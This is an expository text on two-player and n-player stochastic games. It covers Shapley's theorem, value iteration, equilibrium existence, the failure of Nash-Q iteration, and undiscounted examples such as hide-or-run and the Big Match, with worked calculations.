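An equilibrium from one state can include foolish behaviour in states that play never reaches. Suppose that user 1 transmits immediately in RR but never transmits in RD, while user 2 transmits only in DR. From RR, both messages get through with certainty, so neither user can gain by changing strategy. But if play started in RD, user 1 would wait forever even though the channel is free.

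Kwiatkowska and colleagues rule this out by requiring the profile to be an equilibrium from every state, and they call such a profile a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In game theory, the term usually has a stronger meaning: the profile must be an equilibrium after every history, including those it makes impossible.

These definitions can differ when strategies use memory. Suppose user 1 transmits in RD and in the first slot of a game that starts in RR, but waits forever in RR if both users were silent in the first slot. User 2 again transmits only in DR. From each of the five states, every user who still has a message and energy delivers with certainty, so the profile is an equilibrium from every state. But after a silent first slot, both users would wait forever, even though either could deliver by transmitting.

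The definitions agree for memoryless profiles and discounted objectives. After $t$ steps that end in $s$, the rewards already collected are fixed, and any gain from changing strategy is $\gamma^t$ times a gain available when the game starts in $s$.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount factor of $\gamma$ has the same effect on the expected total as a constant chance $1 - \gamma$ of stopping after each step, as we saw for Shapley's original model. We can turn a discounted game into a CSG that stops in this way by multiplying every transition probability by $\gamma$ and letting the remaining probability lead to an absorbing state without rewards.

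In Shapley's games, the stopping probability can vary with the state and the joint action, as long as it is always at least some $p > 0$. We can turn these games back into discounted ones by setting $\gamma = 1 - p$, dividing each transition probability by $\gamma$, and sending any leftover probability to an absorbing state with reward 0. For example, if $p = 0.1$ and some joint action lets the game continue with probability 0.6, the new game continues with probability $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$. Discounting then reduces the weight of the future to $0.9 \cdot 2/3 = 0.6$, as in the original game.

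Henzinger and Thejaswini's stopping games are more general because some steps may have no chance of ending the game. But there are a number $N$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that the game ends within any $N$ steps with probability at least $p$. Rewards after the next $N$ steps therefore count for at most $1 - p$ of their value in expectation. The proof below also works for these games if we look at $N$ steps at a time instead of one.

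### Shapley's theorem

In 1953, Shapley proved that two-player zero-sum games of this kind have a value from every state, and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies. The proof follows the one for discounted MDPs, with the value of a matrix game in place of the maximum. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* gives a compact modern version.

Let $V$ be any list of numbers, one for each state. Imagine that the players take one step from $s$ and that player 1 then receives $V(s')$ for the state $s'$ they reach, discounted by $\gamma$. This is a matrix game with the entries

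$$z_{ab} = r(s, (a,b)) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s, (a,b))(s')\, V(s'),$$

where $a$ is player 1's action and $b$ is player 2's. By the minimax theorem it has a value, which we write $(TV)(s)$. Doing this in every state turns the list $V$ into a new list $TV$. If $V$ gives the right value for the future from every state, one more step should not change it, so we look for a list with $TV = V$.

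**Small changes to a matrix have small effects on its value.** Suppose that two matrices $Z$ and $Z'$ of the same size differ by at most $d$ in every entry. Player 1's optimal strategy for $Z$ earns at least $\mathrm{val}(Z)$ there against every column, so it earns at least $\mathrm{val}(Z) - d$ in $Z'$. Hence $\mathrm{val}(Z') \ge \mathrm{val}(Z) - d$. Swapping the matrices gives

$$|\mathrm{val}(Z) - \mathrm{val}(Z')| \le d.$$

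**$T$ brings any two lists closer together.** Let $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. The two matrix games for $s$ have the same rewards, and the averages of $V$ and $W$ over the next state differ by at most $d$, so the games' entries differ by at most $\gamma d$. Their values, $(TV)(s)$ and $(TW)(s)$, therefore also differ by at most $\gamma d$.

As in the proof for MDPs, applying $T$ repeatedly therefore brings every starting list to the same limit $V^*$, the only list that $T$ leaves unchanged ($TV^* = V^*$).

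**$V^*(s)$ is the value of the game from $s$.** In each state $s$, let player 1 use an optimal strategy for the matrix game with entries based on $V^*$. Player 2 may choose actions in any way that depends on the history, but player 1's mix is good against every column. Whatever history $h$ has led to the current state $s_t$, we therefore have

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid h \,\right] \ge V^*(s_t).$$

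Multiplying by $\gamma^t$, taking expectations and adding up the first $k$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t r_t\right] + \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_k)\right] \ge V^*(s_0).$$

The second term tends to 0 as $k$ grows, so player 1 is guaranteed at least $V^*(s_0)$. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $V^*(s_0)$ by playing optimally in the same matrix games. So $V^*(s_0)$ is the value, and both strategies are memoryless and optimal, even among strategies that use memory.

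The proof also shows how much a player loses by solving the matrix games only approximately. If player 1's mix in each of them is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, each inequality has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the errors add up to at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 at each step costs at most 0.1 overall.

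In a turn-based game, each matrix has only one row or one column, so both players have pure optimal strategies. Hansen and Nie credit this observation to Shapley also.

### Value iteration

Applying $T$ again and again is called value iteration. Take a game in which two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 receives 1 and the game ends. If they differ, player 1 receives nothing and the players try again. With $v$ for the value of the game, the matrix is

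| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1 | $\gamma v$ |
| **T** | $\gamma v$ | 1 |

Both players should show each side with probability 1/2, which gives $v = (1 + \gamma v)/2$, so $v = 1/(2 - \gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $10/11 \approx 0.909$. Player 2 cannot avoid a match for long, but each mismatch makes player 1's eventual reward worth 10% less.

Starting from 0, value iteration produces 0.5, 0.725, 0.826 and so on, which are the values of the game limited to one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on. With one round, player 1 wins with probability 1/2. A second round gives player 1 another chance to win, which adds $0.5 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.225$ to the value.

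In general, if the first iteration changes no entry by more than $d$, the second changes none by more than $\gamma d$, the third by more than $\gamma^2 d$, and so on. After $k$ iterations, the remaining changes to any entry add up to at most $\gamma^k d/(1-\gamma)$, so every entry is within that distance of the value. For this game, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 59 iterations. Six are actually enough, because the game continues only half the time and each iteration therefore multiplies the error by 0.45 instead of 0.9.

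The optimal probabilities in this game are the same however many rounds remain. That changes if a match on heads pays 2 and a match on tails still pays 1. Write $c$ for the discounted value of continuing after a mismatch. Compared with a mismatch, a match on heads is worth $2 - c$ more to player 1, and a match on tails is worth $1 - c$ more. To make player 2 indifferent between the two sides, player 1 must show heads and tails in the ratio $1 - c$ to $2 - c$. The value of the matrix game is then $(2 - c^2)/(3 - 2c)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives:

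| Rounds left | Value | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.098 |
| No limit | 0.990 | 0.089 |

When many rounds remain, player 1 loses very little from a mismatch, and a match on tails is only slightly better for player 1 than trying again. Player 2 therefore risks little by showing tails unless player 1 shows tails most of the time. With a fixed number of rounds, players need to know how many are left, but with no limit the same probabilities are optimal in every round.

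The last value in the table is exactly $(3 - \sqrt{1.08})/1.98$, which is irrational even though every reward in the game is a whole number and the discount factor is rational. Value iteration that starts from rational numbers converges to such a number but never reaches it.

### The payoff of a profile and the value of the game

Garrido-Merchán uses the two-state game from the previous section to distinguish two numbers that are easy to confuse. In that game, the players alternate between matching pennies and a second matrix game with rows $(0, 3)$ and $(2, -1)$. The original pair of strategies gave player 1 an expected discounted total of 6.711 starting from the first state.

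To find the value, we first solve the two matrix games. The players' actions do not affect the next state here, so the future adds the same amount to every entry of a matrix and does not change the optimal strategies. Matching pennies has value 0. In the second game, if player 1 picks Top with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2 - 2p$ against Left and $4p - 1$ against Right. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, where both are 1, so the value is 1. Therefore

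$$V^*(1) = 0 + 0.9\,V^*(2), \qquad V^*(2) = 1 + 0.9\,V^*(1),$$

which gives $V^*(1) \approx 4.737$ and $V^*(2) \approx 5.263$.

Player 1 earned 1.974 more than the value because the original player 2 played badly. An optimal player 2 picks Left with probability 2/3, not 1/4, and shows heads half the time. Against that opponent, player 1 can't earn more than 4.737 with any strategy. The cautious strategy from the previous section, in which player 1 plays both actions with equal probability in both states, is optimal for player 1.

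Garrido-Merchán points out that when agents train by self-play, their average reward measures how a pair of strategies perform together, not how good either one is alone. To measure how good player 1's strategy is in a zero-sum game, we have to find player 2's best response to it, as Littman tried to do by training challengers.

### Equilibria for any number of players

Two papers extended the existence result to games with more than two players or with goals that are not opposed. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved it for discounted games and let each player have a different discount factor. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, used a positive stopping probability instead of discounting and allowed infinite action sets, provided they are compact. Every finite discounted CSG therefore has a Nash equilibrium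 in memoryless strategies.

The fixed point in this proof is a strategy profile instead of a list of values. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of memoryless profiles. Each profile consists of one distribution for each player and state, so $\Sigma$ is closed, bounded and convex. In the channel game, $\Sigma$ is a four-dimensional cube, because a profile consists of two probabilities of transmitting in RR, one in DR and one in RD.

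Given a profile $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$, player $i$ faces an MDP created by the other players' strategies. Let $W_i^\sigma(s)$ be the optimal value of that MDP from $s$. It satisfies

$$W_i^\sigma(s) = \max_{a_i \in A_i(s)} \left[\, r_i(s, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} P_i(s' \mid s, a_i)\, W_i^\sigma(s') \right].$$

A memoryless strategy is a best response from every state exactly when it gives positive probability only to actions that attain this maximum. Let $B_i(\sigma)$ be the set of such strategies for player $i$, and let $B(\sigma)$ be the set of profiles in which each player $i$ uses a strategy from $B_i(\sigma)$.

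We need $B(\sigma)$ to be convex. This is less obvious than for a one-shot game, because averaging two memoryless strategies in each state need not average their payoffs. For example, suppose a user alone on the channel transmits with probability $x$ in every slot and receives 1 for delivering the message. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted payoff is $x/(0.1 + 0.9x)$, which is 0 for $x = 0$, 1 for $x = 1$, and about 0.91 for $x = 1/2$. But $B_i(\sigma)$ is still convex, because if two strategies use only maximising actions, so does every average of them. It is not empty because at least one action attains the maximum in each state.

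The sets $B(\sigma)$ must also vary with $\sigma$ in a suitable way: if $\sigma^k \to \sigma$, $\tau^k \to \tau$ and $\tau^k \in B(\sigma^k)$ for every $k$, then $\tau \in B(\sigma)$. To see why this holds, take an action that $\tau_i$ uses with positive probability in some state. For all large $k$, the strategy $\tau_i^k$ uses it too, so it attains the maximum in the MDP created by $\sigma^k$. Both sides of the Bellman equation change continuously with the profile, so the action also attains the maximum in the limit. (The optimal values $W_i^\sigma$ are continuous because the rewards and transition probabilities of the MDP are, and discounting limits the effect of small changes in them.)

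These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so some profile $\sigma$ belongs to $B(\sigma)$. In this profile, every player's strategy is an optimal policy in the MDP defined by the other players' strategies.

A player cannot gain by using memory against memoryless opponents, because the opponents' next actions depend only on the current state. The profile is therefore an equilibrium from every state and, because it is memoryless, after every history. It is also commonly called a Markov perfect equilibrium, as in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

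Kakutani's theorem does not limit the number of equilibria. In the channel game with $q = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose that each user receives 1 for delivering their own message. A user alone with a free channel should transmit immediately. In RR, there are two pure equilibria: one user transmits and receives 1, while the other waits one slot and receives 0.9. There is also one in which both randomise. Suppose that each transmits in RR with probability $y$, and let $v$ be the payoff. Both actions must be equally good, so

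$$v = 1 - \frac{y}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v = 0.9\,y + 0.9\,(1-y)\,v.$$

Combining these gives $9y^2 + y - 2 = 0$, so $y \approx 0.419$ and $v \approx 0.790$. Both users are worse off than in either pure equilibrium, but neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

No other memoryless profile is an equilibrium from every state. If one user always transmits in RR, the other should wait, and if one never transmits there, the other should transmit. If one randomises, the other must transmit with probability 0.419, so it also randomises.

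To choose among equilibria, Kwiatkowska and colleagues look for one with the largest sum of payoffs. This excludes the randomised equilibrium here, but the two pure ones both total 1.9, so the users still need some way to agree on who goes first.

### Why Shapley's iteration does not carry over

Shapley's proof for zero-sum games also gives a method for finding the solution. Garrido-Merchán describes an extension of this method to other games and explains why it fails in general. The extension starts with a list of future payoffs for every player, finds an equilibrium of the resulting one-shot game in each state, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the new list. The Nash-Q algorithm is based on this idea.

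A one-shot game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. The stag hunt, for example, has one in which both hunters get 4 and one in which both get 3. The players must all use the same rule to choose an equilibrium.

Such a rule does not restore the contraction. Suppose that the players always choose the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, and consider this version of the stag hunt:

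| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, $h$ |
| **Hare** | $h$, 1 | 3, 3 |

If $h = 3.99$, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and both players get 4. If $h = 4.01$, each player does better by hunting hares whatever the other does, so both get 3 in the only equilibrium. Changing the matrix by 0.02 has changed the payoffs by 1. In a zero-sum game, the same change could have moved the value by at most 0.02, because a strategy that guarantees a payoff in one matrix guarantees nearly as much in any matrix close to it. An equilibrium payoff, by contrast, depends on what the other player does, and a small change in the payoffs can give that player a reason to do something else.

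Nash-Q has a convergence theorem, but its conditions are demanding. Either every one-shot game that comes up during learning must have an outcome that is best for all players, or every one must have a saddle point. In both cases, the players must consistently choose equilibria of that type. Garrido-Merchán notes that no one can check these conditions in advance and that they effectively limit the theorem to cooperative and zero-sum games.

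Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman found a more basic obstacle in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*. Their example is a turn-based game with two states and $\gamma = 3/4$. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can keep the game in the current state or move it to the other.

| State | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
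| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back so that player 1 can send it again, which gives player 2 another 3. But if player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too, and if player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send. So no pure memoryless profile is an equilibrium, even though the players never act at the same time. In a zero-sum turn-based game, by contrast, both players have pure optimal strategies.

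In the only memoryless equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Player 2's probability $y$ must make player 1 indifferent between keeping and sending in state 1. Keeping forever gives player 1 $1/(1 - 3/4) = 4$, so player 1's value in state 1 is 4. Sending must give the same value, so $\frac34 V_1(2) = 4$ and player 1's value in state 2 is $V_1(2) = 16/3$. In state 2, player 1 gets $3 + \frac34 \cdot \frac{16}{3} = 7$ if player 2 keeps and $\frac34 \cdot 4 = 3$ if player 2 sends. Player 1's expected value there is therefore $7 - 4y$, and setting this equal to $16/3$ gives $y = 5/12$.

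The method of iterating on payoffs works with Q-values. For player $i$, the Q-value of a joint action is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times player $i$'s expected future payoff, assuming that everyone follows the equilibrium afterwards. In this game, the Q-values are:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1, keep** | 4 | 4 |
| **State 1, send** | 4 | 6 |
| **State 2, keep** | 7 | 4 |
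| **State 2, send** | 3 | 4 |

In each state, the player who chooses has two equal Q-values. These values show that the player is indifferent, but not which probabilities keep the other player indifferent.

If player 1 instead receives 0.25 rather than 0 for sending, and 3.25 rather than 3 when player 2 keeps, then in the equilibrium of the new game player 2 sends with probability 1/2, and player 1's value in state 2 is 5 instead of 16/3. The Q-values are the same as before. For example, sending in state 1 is still worth $0.25 + \frac34 \cdot 5 = 4$ to player 1, and player 2 keeping in state 2 is still worth $3.25 + \frac34 \cdot 5 = 7$ to player 1.

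Any method that calculates memoryless strategies from the Q-values alone must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every two-state game of this type without a pure memoryless equilibrium has such a counterpart. They leave open whether methods that also track each state's value could avoid the problem. In this example, the state values would be enough, because player 1's value in state 2 is $7 - 4y$, which determines $y$.

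If we apply the iteration to the original game, starting from zero, the players' choices follow the same cycle as their preferences. Both players keep in the first round. Player 1 switches to sending in the second, and player 2 does the same in the third. Player 1 goes back to keeping in the fourth, and player 2 in the fifth. The values never converge to those of the equilibrium, whatever rule the players use to choose among equilibria.

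Zinkevich and colleagues suggest using the iteration's cycle as a solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of memoryless profiles, and no player gains by changing strategy at any point. The sequence is the iteration's choices in reverse order, because each round of the iteration adds a step at the beginning of the game, not the end. Players must keep track of the time step to follow such an equilibrium, so it is not memoryless.

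Experiments also tested the iteration on random games with $\gamma = 0.75$. In turn-based games with two to five states, it settled into a cycle of at most 100 rounds in 99.99% of cases. But in 26% of simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions per player, none of eight versions of the method converged to a memoryless equilibrium. One version found cyclic equilibria in about 99% of cases, although these were correlated equilibria, in which a referee recommends an action to each player and no one gains by ignoring the advice.

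The existence theorem still applies to all of these games, so each has a memoryless Nash equilibrium, though the iteration may fail to find it. The equilibrium probabilities can also be irrational. Hansen and Nie prove that a two-player turn-based game with rational rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor always has a memoryless equilibrium with rational probabilities, but they construct three-player turn-based games whose only memoryless equilibrium includes irrational probabilities.

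## What happens between two opponents when the future is not discounted?

Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant, and the existence proofs for discounted games rely on this. Discounting does not suit many goals, however. A robot may need to reach its charger no matter how long it takes, and the operator of a server may care about its average speed over years. As before, player 1 maximises the objective and player 2 minimises it. Such games still have a value, but a player may be able to get close to it without being able to guarantee it exactly, and getting close may require memory.

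### Everett's theorem

Suppose player 1 wants to reach a set $T$ of target states, which we can take to be absorbing. Hugh Everett proved in 1957 that this game has a value from every state and that both players have memoryless ε-optimal strategies for every $\varepsilon > 0$. He also showed that a value exists in recursive games, where the payoff depends on which absorbing state the play reaches and is 0 if it reaches none. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) describes this result as the undiscounted counterpart of Shapley's theorem.

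For reachability, there is a short proof that uses Shapley's theorem. Let $V_n(s)$ be the value of the game in which player 1 has to reach $T$ within $n$ steps. More time cannot hurt player 1, so these numbers rise towards a limit $w(s)$. Each $V_{n+1}(s)$ is the value of a matrix game whose entries are the expected values of $V_n$ at the next state. Since the value of a matrix game changes continuously with its entries, $w(s)$ is the value of the matrix game with the entries

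$$z_{ab} = \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s, (a,b))(s')\, w(s').$$

**Player 2 can keep the probability of reaching $T$ at or below $w$.** If player 2 uses an optimal strategy for this matrix game in each state, the expected value of $w$ never rises, whatever player 1 does. Since $w$ is 1 in every target state, the probability of reaching $T$ within $k$ steps is at most $\mathbb{E}[w(s_k)] \le w(s_0)$. This holds for every $k$, so player 1 reaches $T$ with probability at most $w(s_0)$.

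**Player 1 can guarantee a probability arbitrarily close to $w(s)$.** If player 1 receives a payoff of $\gamma^t$ for reaching the target $T$ at step $t$, the game is discounted, so player 1 has a memoryless strategy that guarantees its value $v_\gamma(s)$. No payoff exceeds 1, so the same strategy reaches $T$ with probability at least $v_\gamma(s)$. Player 1 could also play to reach $T$ within $n$ steps, which earns at least $\gamma^n$ on success, so $v_\gamma(s) \ge \gamma^n V_n(s)$. Choosing a large $n$, and then $\gamma$ close enough to 1, brings this lower bound as close to $w(s)$ as we like.

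The proof gives player 2 an optimal strategy but player 1 only ε-optimal ones. This asymmetry, which Asadi and Chatterjee also state, is unavoidable.

### Hide-or-run

*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) analyses a game in which player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. Player 2 has a single snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs while player 2 waits or throws. If player 1 runs, player 1 loses if player 2 throws and gets home if player 2 waits. If player 1 hides and player 2 throws, the snowball misses and player 1 can walk home. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, they play another round.

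With $v$ for the value, the matrix game is:

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide** | $v$ | 1 |
| **Run** | 1 | 0 |

If player 1 runs with probability $p$, the chance of success is $(1-p)v + p$ against waiting and $1-p$ against throwing. These are equal when $p = (1-v)/(2-v)$, which makes the value of the matrix $1/(2-v)$. So

$$v = \frac{1}{2 - v},$$

which is the same as $(1-v)^2 = 0$. The value is therefore 1.

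Value iteration from 0 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching $n/(n+1)$ after $n$ iterations. These are the values of the game when player 1 has only $n$ rounds. With $k$ rounds left, player 1 should run with probability $1/(k+1)$. This is the same as choosing uniformly at random among $n+1$ plans, which are to run in a particular one of the $n$ rounds or never to run. Exactly one plan fails whatever player 2 does, namely running in the round when player 2 throws, or never running if player 2 never throws.

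Without a deadline, player 1 can run with the same small probability $p$ in every round. If player 2 throws at some point, player 1 runs in that round with probability at most $p$. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually runs and gets home. The strategy therefore succeeds with probability at least $1-p$. Against an opponent who always waits, player 1 takes an average of $1/p$ rounds to run, so guaranteeing a 99% chance of success with $p = 0.01$ can take about 100 rounds.

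No strategy for player 1 guarantees success with probability 1. If player 1 never runs, player 2 can wait forever. Otherwise, there is a first round in which player 1 runs with some probability $p > 0$ if player 2 has not thrown yet. Player 2 can wait until that round and then throw, which hits player 1 with probability $p$.

A Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a pair of optimal strategies, so hide-or-run has no exact Nash equilibrium. It does have an ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. For example, player 1 can run with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round while player 2 uses any strategy.

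De Alfaro and colleagues call a target limit-sure if player 1 can reach it with probability as close to 1 as desired, and almost-sure if a single strategy reaches it with probability 1. A target is sure if player 1 can reach it on every possible play. In the previous section's game of matching coins, player 1 is almost sure to match eventually by tossing a fair coin in each round, but not sure, because the coins could differ forever. Getting home in hide-or-run is limit-sure but not almost-sure, because no single strategy gets player 1 home with probability 1.

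In some reachability games, player 1 has an optimal strategy. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) proves that player 1 then also has a memoryless optimal strategy.

### An opponent who does better than the value

In hide-or-run, player 2 has a strategy that keeps player 1's chance of winning below the game's value of 1, whatever player 1 does. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger call such a strategy hyperoptimal. In their example, player 2 throws with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. If player 1 ever runs with positive probability, the snowball hits with positive probability. If player 1 never runs, there is about a 58% chance that player 2 never throws and player 1 stays behind the hill forever. Player 1 can make success almost certain by hiding for a long time before running, but cannot guarantee it.

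This strategy depends on the round number, so it needs unlimited memory. A secret coin toss before the game also works. On heads, player 2 never throws, and on tails, player 2 throws with probability 1/2 in every round. Player 1 is then in the same position as user 1 in the channel game when the opponent has secretly tossed a coin.

Player 2 may have no hyperoptimal strategy even when player 1 has no optimal one. Asadi and colleagues show this with an exploding snowball. If player 2 throws it while player 1 is hiding, player 1 gets 1/2 instead of 1. The value is now 1/2, and player 1 again has no optimal strategy. But player 2 has no hyperoptimal strategy either, because player 1 can answer any strategy with one that earns at least 1/2 on average. If player 2 throws with probability at most 1/2 in some round, player 1 can hide until that round and then run. If player 2 throws with probability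 above 1/2 in every round, player 1 can hide until the throw comes and get exactly 1/2.

### Why Markov decision processes are easier

In a finite MDP, some pure, memoryless policy reaches the target with the highest possible probability. This follows from a theorem that Blackwell proved in 1962. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) explains the theorem as follows. The discounted payoff of a pure, memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two different such ratios are equal at only finitely many values of $\gamma$. Since there are finitely many pure, memoryless policies, one of them must be optimal for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

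Suppose the decision-maker receives a reward of $\gamma^t$ for reaching the target at step $t$, and let $f$ be that policy. By the argument for player 1 in Everett's theorem, $f$ reaches the target with probability at least $v_\gamma(s)$ for every $\gamma$ near 1. Since $v_\gamma(s)$ tends to $w(s)$ as $\gamma$ tends to 1, $f$ reaches the target with probability $w(s)$.

A similar argument works for turn-based games, because both players have pure optimal strategies for every discount factor. It fails for hide-or-run, where player 1's optimal strategy keeps changing as $\gamma$ rises. If success in round $t$ is worth $\gamma^{t-1}$, the value is $1/(1 + \sqrt{1-\gamma})$, as Renault calculates for a game with the same matrix.

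| Discount factor | Value | Optimal probability of running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the value tends to 1 and the probability of running tends to 0. The strategies improve as $\gamma$ increases, but their limit is worthless because a player who runs with probability 0 never gets home if player 2 waits.

### The Big Match

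For limit averages, memoryless strategies may not come close to the value. Dean Gillette introduced the standard example, later called the Big Match, in 1957. In each round, player 2 picks 0 or 1, and player 1 tries to guess the number. A correct guess earns one point. The first time player 1 guesses 1, the game enters an absorbing state, and player 1 receives that round's payoff in every later round.

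| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 guesses 1** | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| **Player 1 guesses 0** | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in each round. Each of player 1's guesses then has a 1/2 chance of being right, including the guess that decides all later payoffs.

If the players know how long the game lasts, player 1 can also guarantee 1/2. With $k$ rounds left, player 1 guesses 1 with probability $1/(k+1)$, the same as the probability of running in hide-or-run with a deadline. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, player 1 guesses 1 with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ in every round, which guarantees half the highest possible discounted total.

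When only the long-run average matters, no memoryless strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. Suppose player 1 guesses 1 with probability $p$ in every round. If $p > 0$, player 2 always picks 0. Player 1 is then certain to guess 1 eventually, and gets 0 from then on. If $p = 0$, player 2 always picks 1, and every guess is wrong.

For example, under the optimal strategy for $\gamma = 0.99$, player 1 guesses 1 with probability 1/101 in each round. Against a player 2 who always picks 0, player 1 earns about 100 points before guessing 1 and nothing afterward. That is an average of 0.1 points per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000.

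Keeping track of the round number does not help either. Suppose player 1's probability of guessing 1 depends only on the round. Player 2 can choose a round $N$ late enough that the probability of player 1's first guess of 1 coming after it is below $\varepsilon$. Player 2 then picks 0 up to round $N$ and 1 from then on. If player 1 guesses 1 by round $N$, the guess is wrong and the payoff is 0 forever. After round $N$, every guess of 0 is wrong, and the probability that player 1 first guesses 1 then is below $\varepsilon$. The long-run average is therefore below $\varepsilon$, so player 1 has to react to what player 2 does.

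### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy in 1968 that comes as close to 1/2 as desired. Renault describes it in this form. Choose a whole number $M$, and let $d$ be the number of correct guesses so far minus the number of wrong ones. In each round, player 1 guesses 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{(d + M + 1)^2}.$$

When player 1 has guessed well, $d$ is large, and player 1 rarely risks ending the game. When $d$ is low, player 2 has picked 1 often, and player 1 becomes more likely to guess 1. If $d$ falls to $-M$, player 1 guesses 1 with certainty.

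To see why these probabilities work, let $N = d + M$. As long as the game continues, give player 1's position the score $N/(2(N+1))$, which is slightly less than 1/2. If player 1 guesses 1, the score becomes 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. For $N \ge 1$, the expected score after the next round is

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)^2} \cdot 1 + \frac{N(N+2)}{(N+1)^2} \cdot \frac{N-1}{2N} = \frac{N}{2(N+1)} \quad \text{if player 2 picks 1,}$$

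$$\frac{1}{(N+1)^2} \cdot 0 + \frac{N(N+2)}{(N+1)^2} \cdot \frac{N+1}{2(N+2)} = \frac{N}{2(N+1)} \quad \text{if player 2 picks 0.}$$

The expected score stays the same whatever player 2 does. (When $N = 0$, the score is 0 and cannot fall.) It starts at $M/(2(M+1))$, so after any number of rounds,

$$\Pr(\text{player 1 guessed 1 correctly}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{play continues}) \;\ge\; \frac{M}{2(M+1)}.$$

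While play continues, $d$ cannot fall below $-M$. Player 1 has therefore earned at least half a point per round so far, minus a total of at most $M/2$. Combining the two bounds, player 1's expected average over the first $n$ rounds is at least

$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2n}.$$

For $M = 9$, the guarantee is $0.45 - 4.5/n$. The strategy's long-run average depends on the opponent:

| Player 2's behaviour | Long-run average for $M = 9$ |
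|---|---|
| Always picks 1 | 1 |
| Always picks 0 | 0.9 |
| Tosses a fair coin in every round | 0.5 |
| Picks 0 for a very long time, then tosses a fair coin in every round | About 0.45 |

In the last row, player 1 wrongly guesses 1 during the first phase with probability of almost 0.1. Otherwise, player 1 averages 1/2.

No strategy for player 1 guarantees exactly 1/2. If player 1 never guesses 1, player 2 can always pick 1, and player 1 averages 0. Otherwise, player 2 can follow a sequence of picks that leads to a round where player 1 first has a positive probability $p$ of guessing 1, pick 0 in that round, and toss a fair coin from then on. Player 1 then averages at most $(1-p)/2$. Like hide-or-run, the Big Match has no exact equilibrium.

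The Big Match is difficult because the opponent can change behaviour over time. An opponent restricted to memoryless strategies is much easier to face. Player 1 can guess 1 with probability 1/2 in the first round, and otherwise guess 0 forever. If player 2 picks 1 with probability $q$ in every round, player 1 averages $q/2 + (1-q)/2 = 1/2$.

### Discounted values as the players become more patient

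To compare discount factors, we now multiply the discounted sum by the discount rate $\lambda = 1 - \gamma$ and write $v_\lambda(s)$ for the resulting value. In the Big Match, this value is 1/2 for every $\lambda$. In hide-or-run, with a reward of 1 in the round of success and in every later round, the value is $1/(1 + \sqrt\lambda)$.

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that $v_\lambda(s)$ converges as $\lambda$ tends to 0, in every finite two-player zero-sum game. For small $\lambda$, it equals a series

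$$v_\lambda(s) = c_0(s) + c_1(s)\,\lambda^{1/q} + c_2(s)\,\lambda^{2/q} + \cdots$$

for some positive whole number $q$. For hide-or-run, $q = 2$ and the series is $1 - \sqrt\lambda + \lambda - \cdots$. In an MDP, no fractional powers are needed, because the value near $\lambda = 0$ is a ratio of polynomials.

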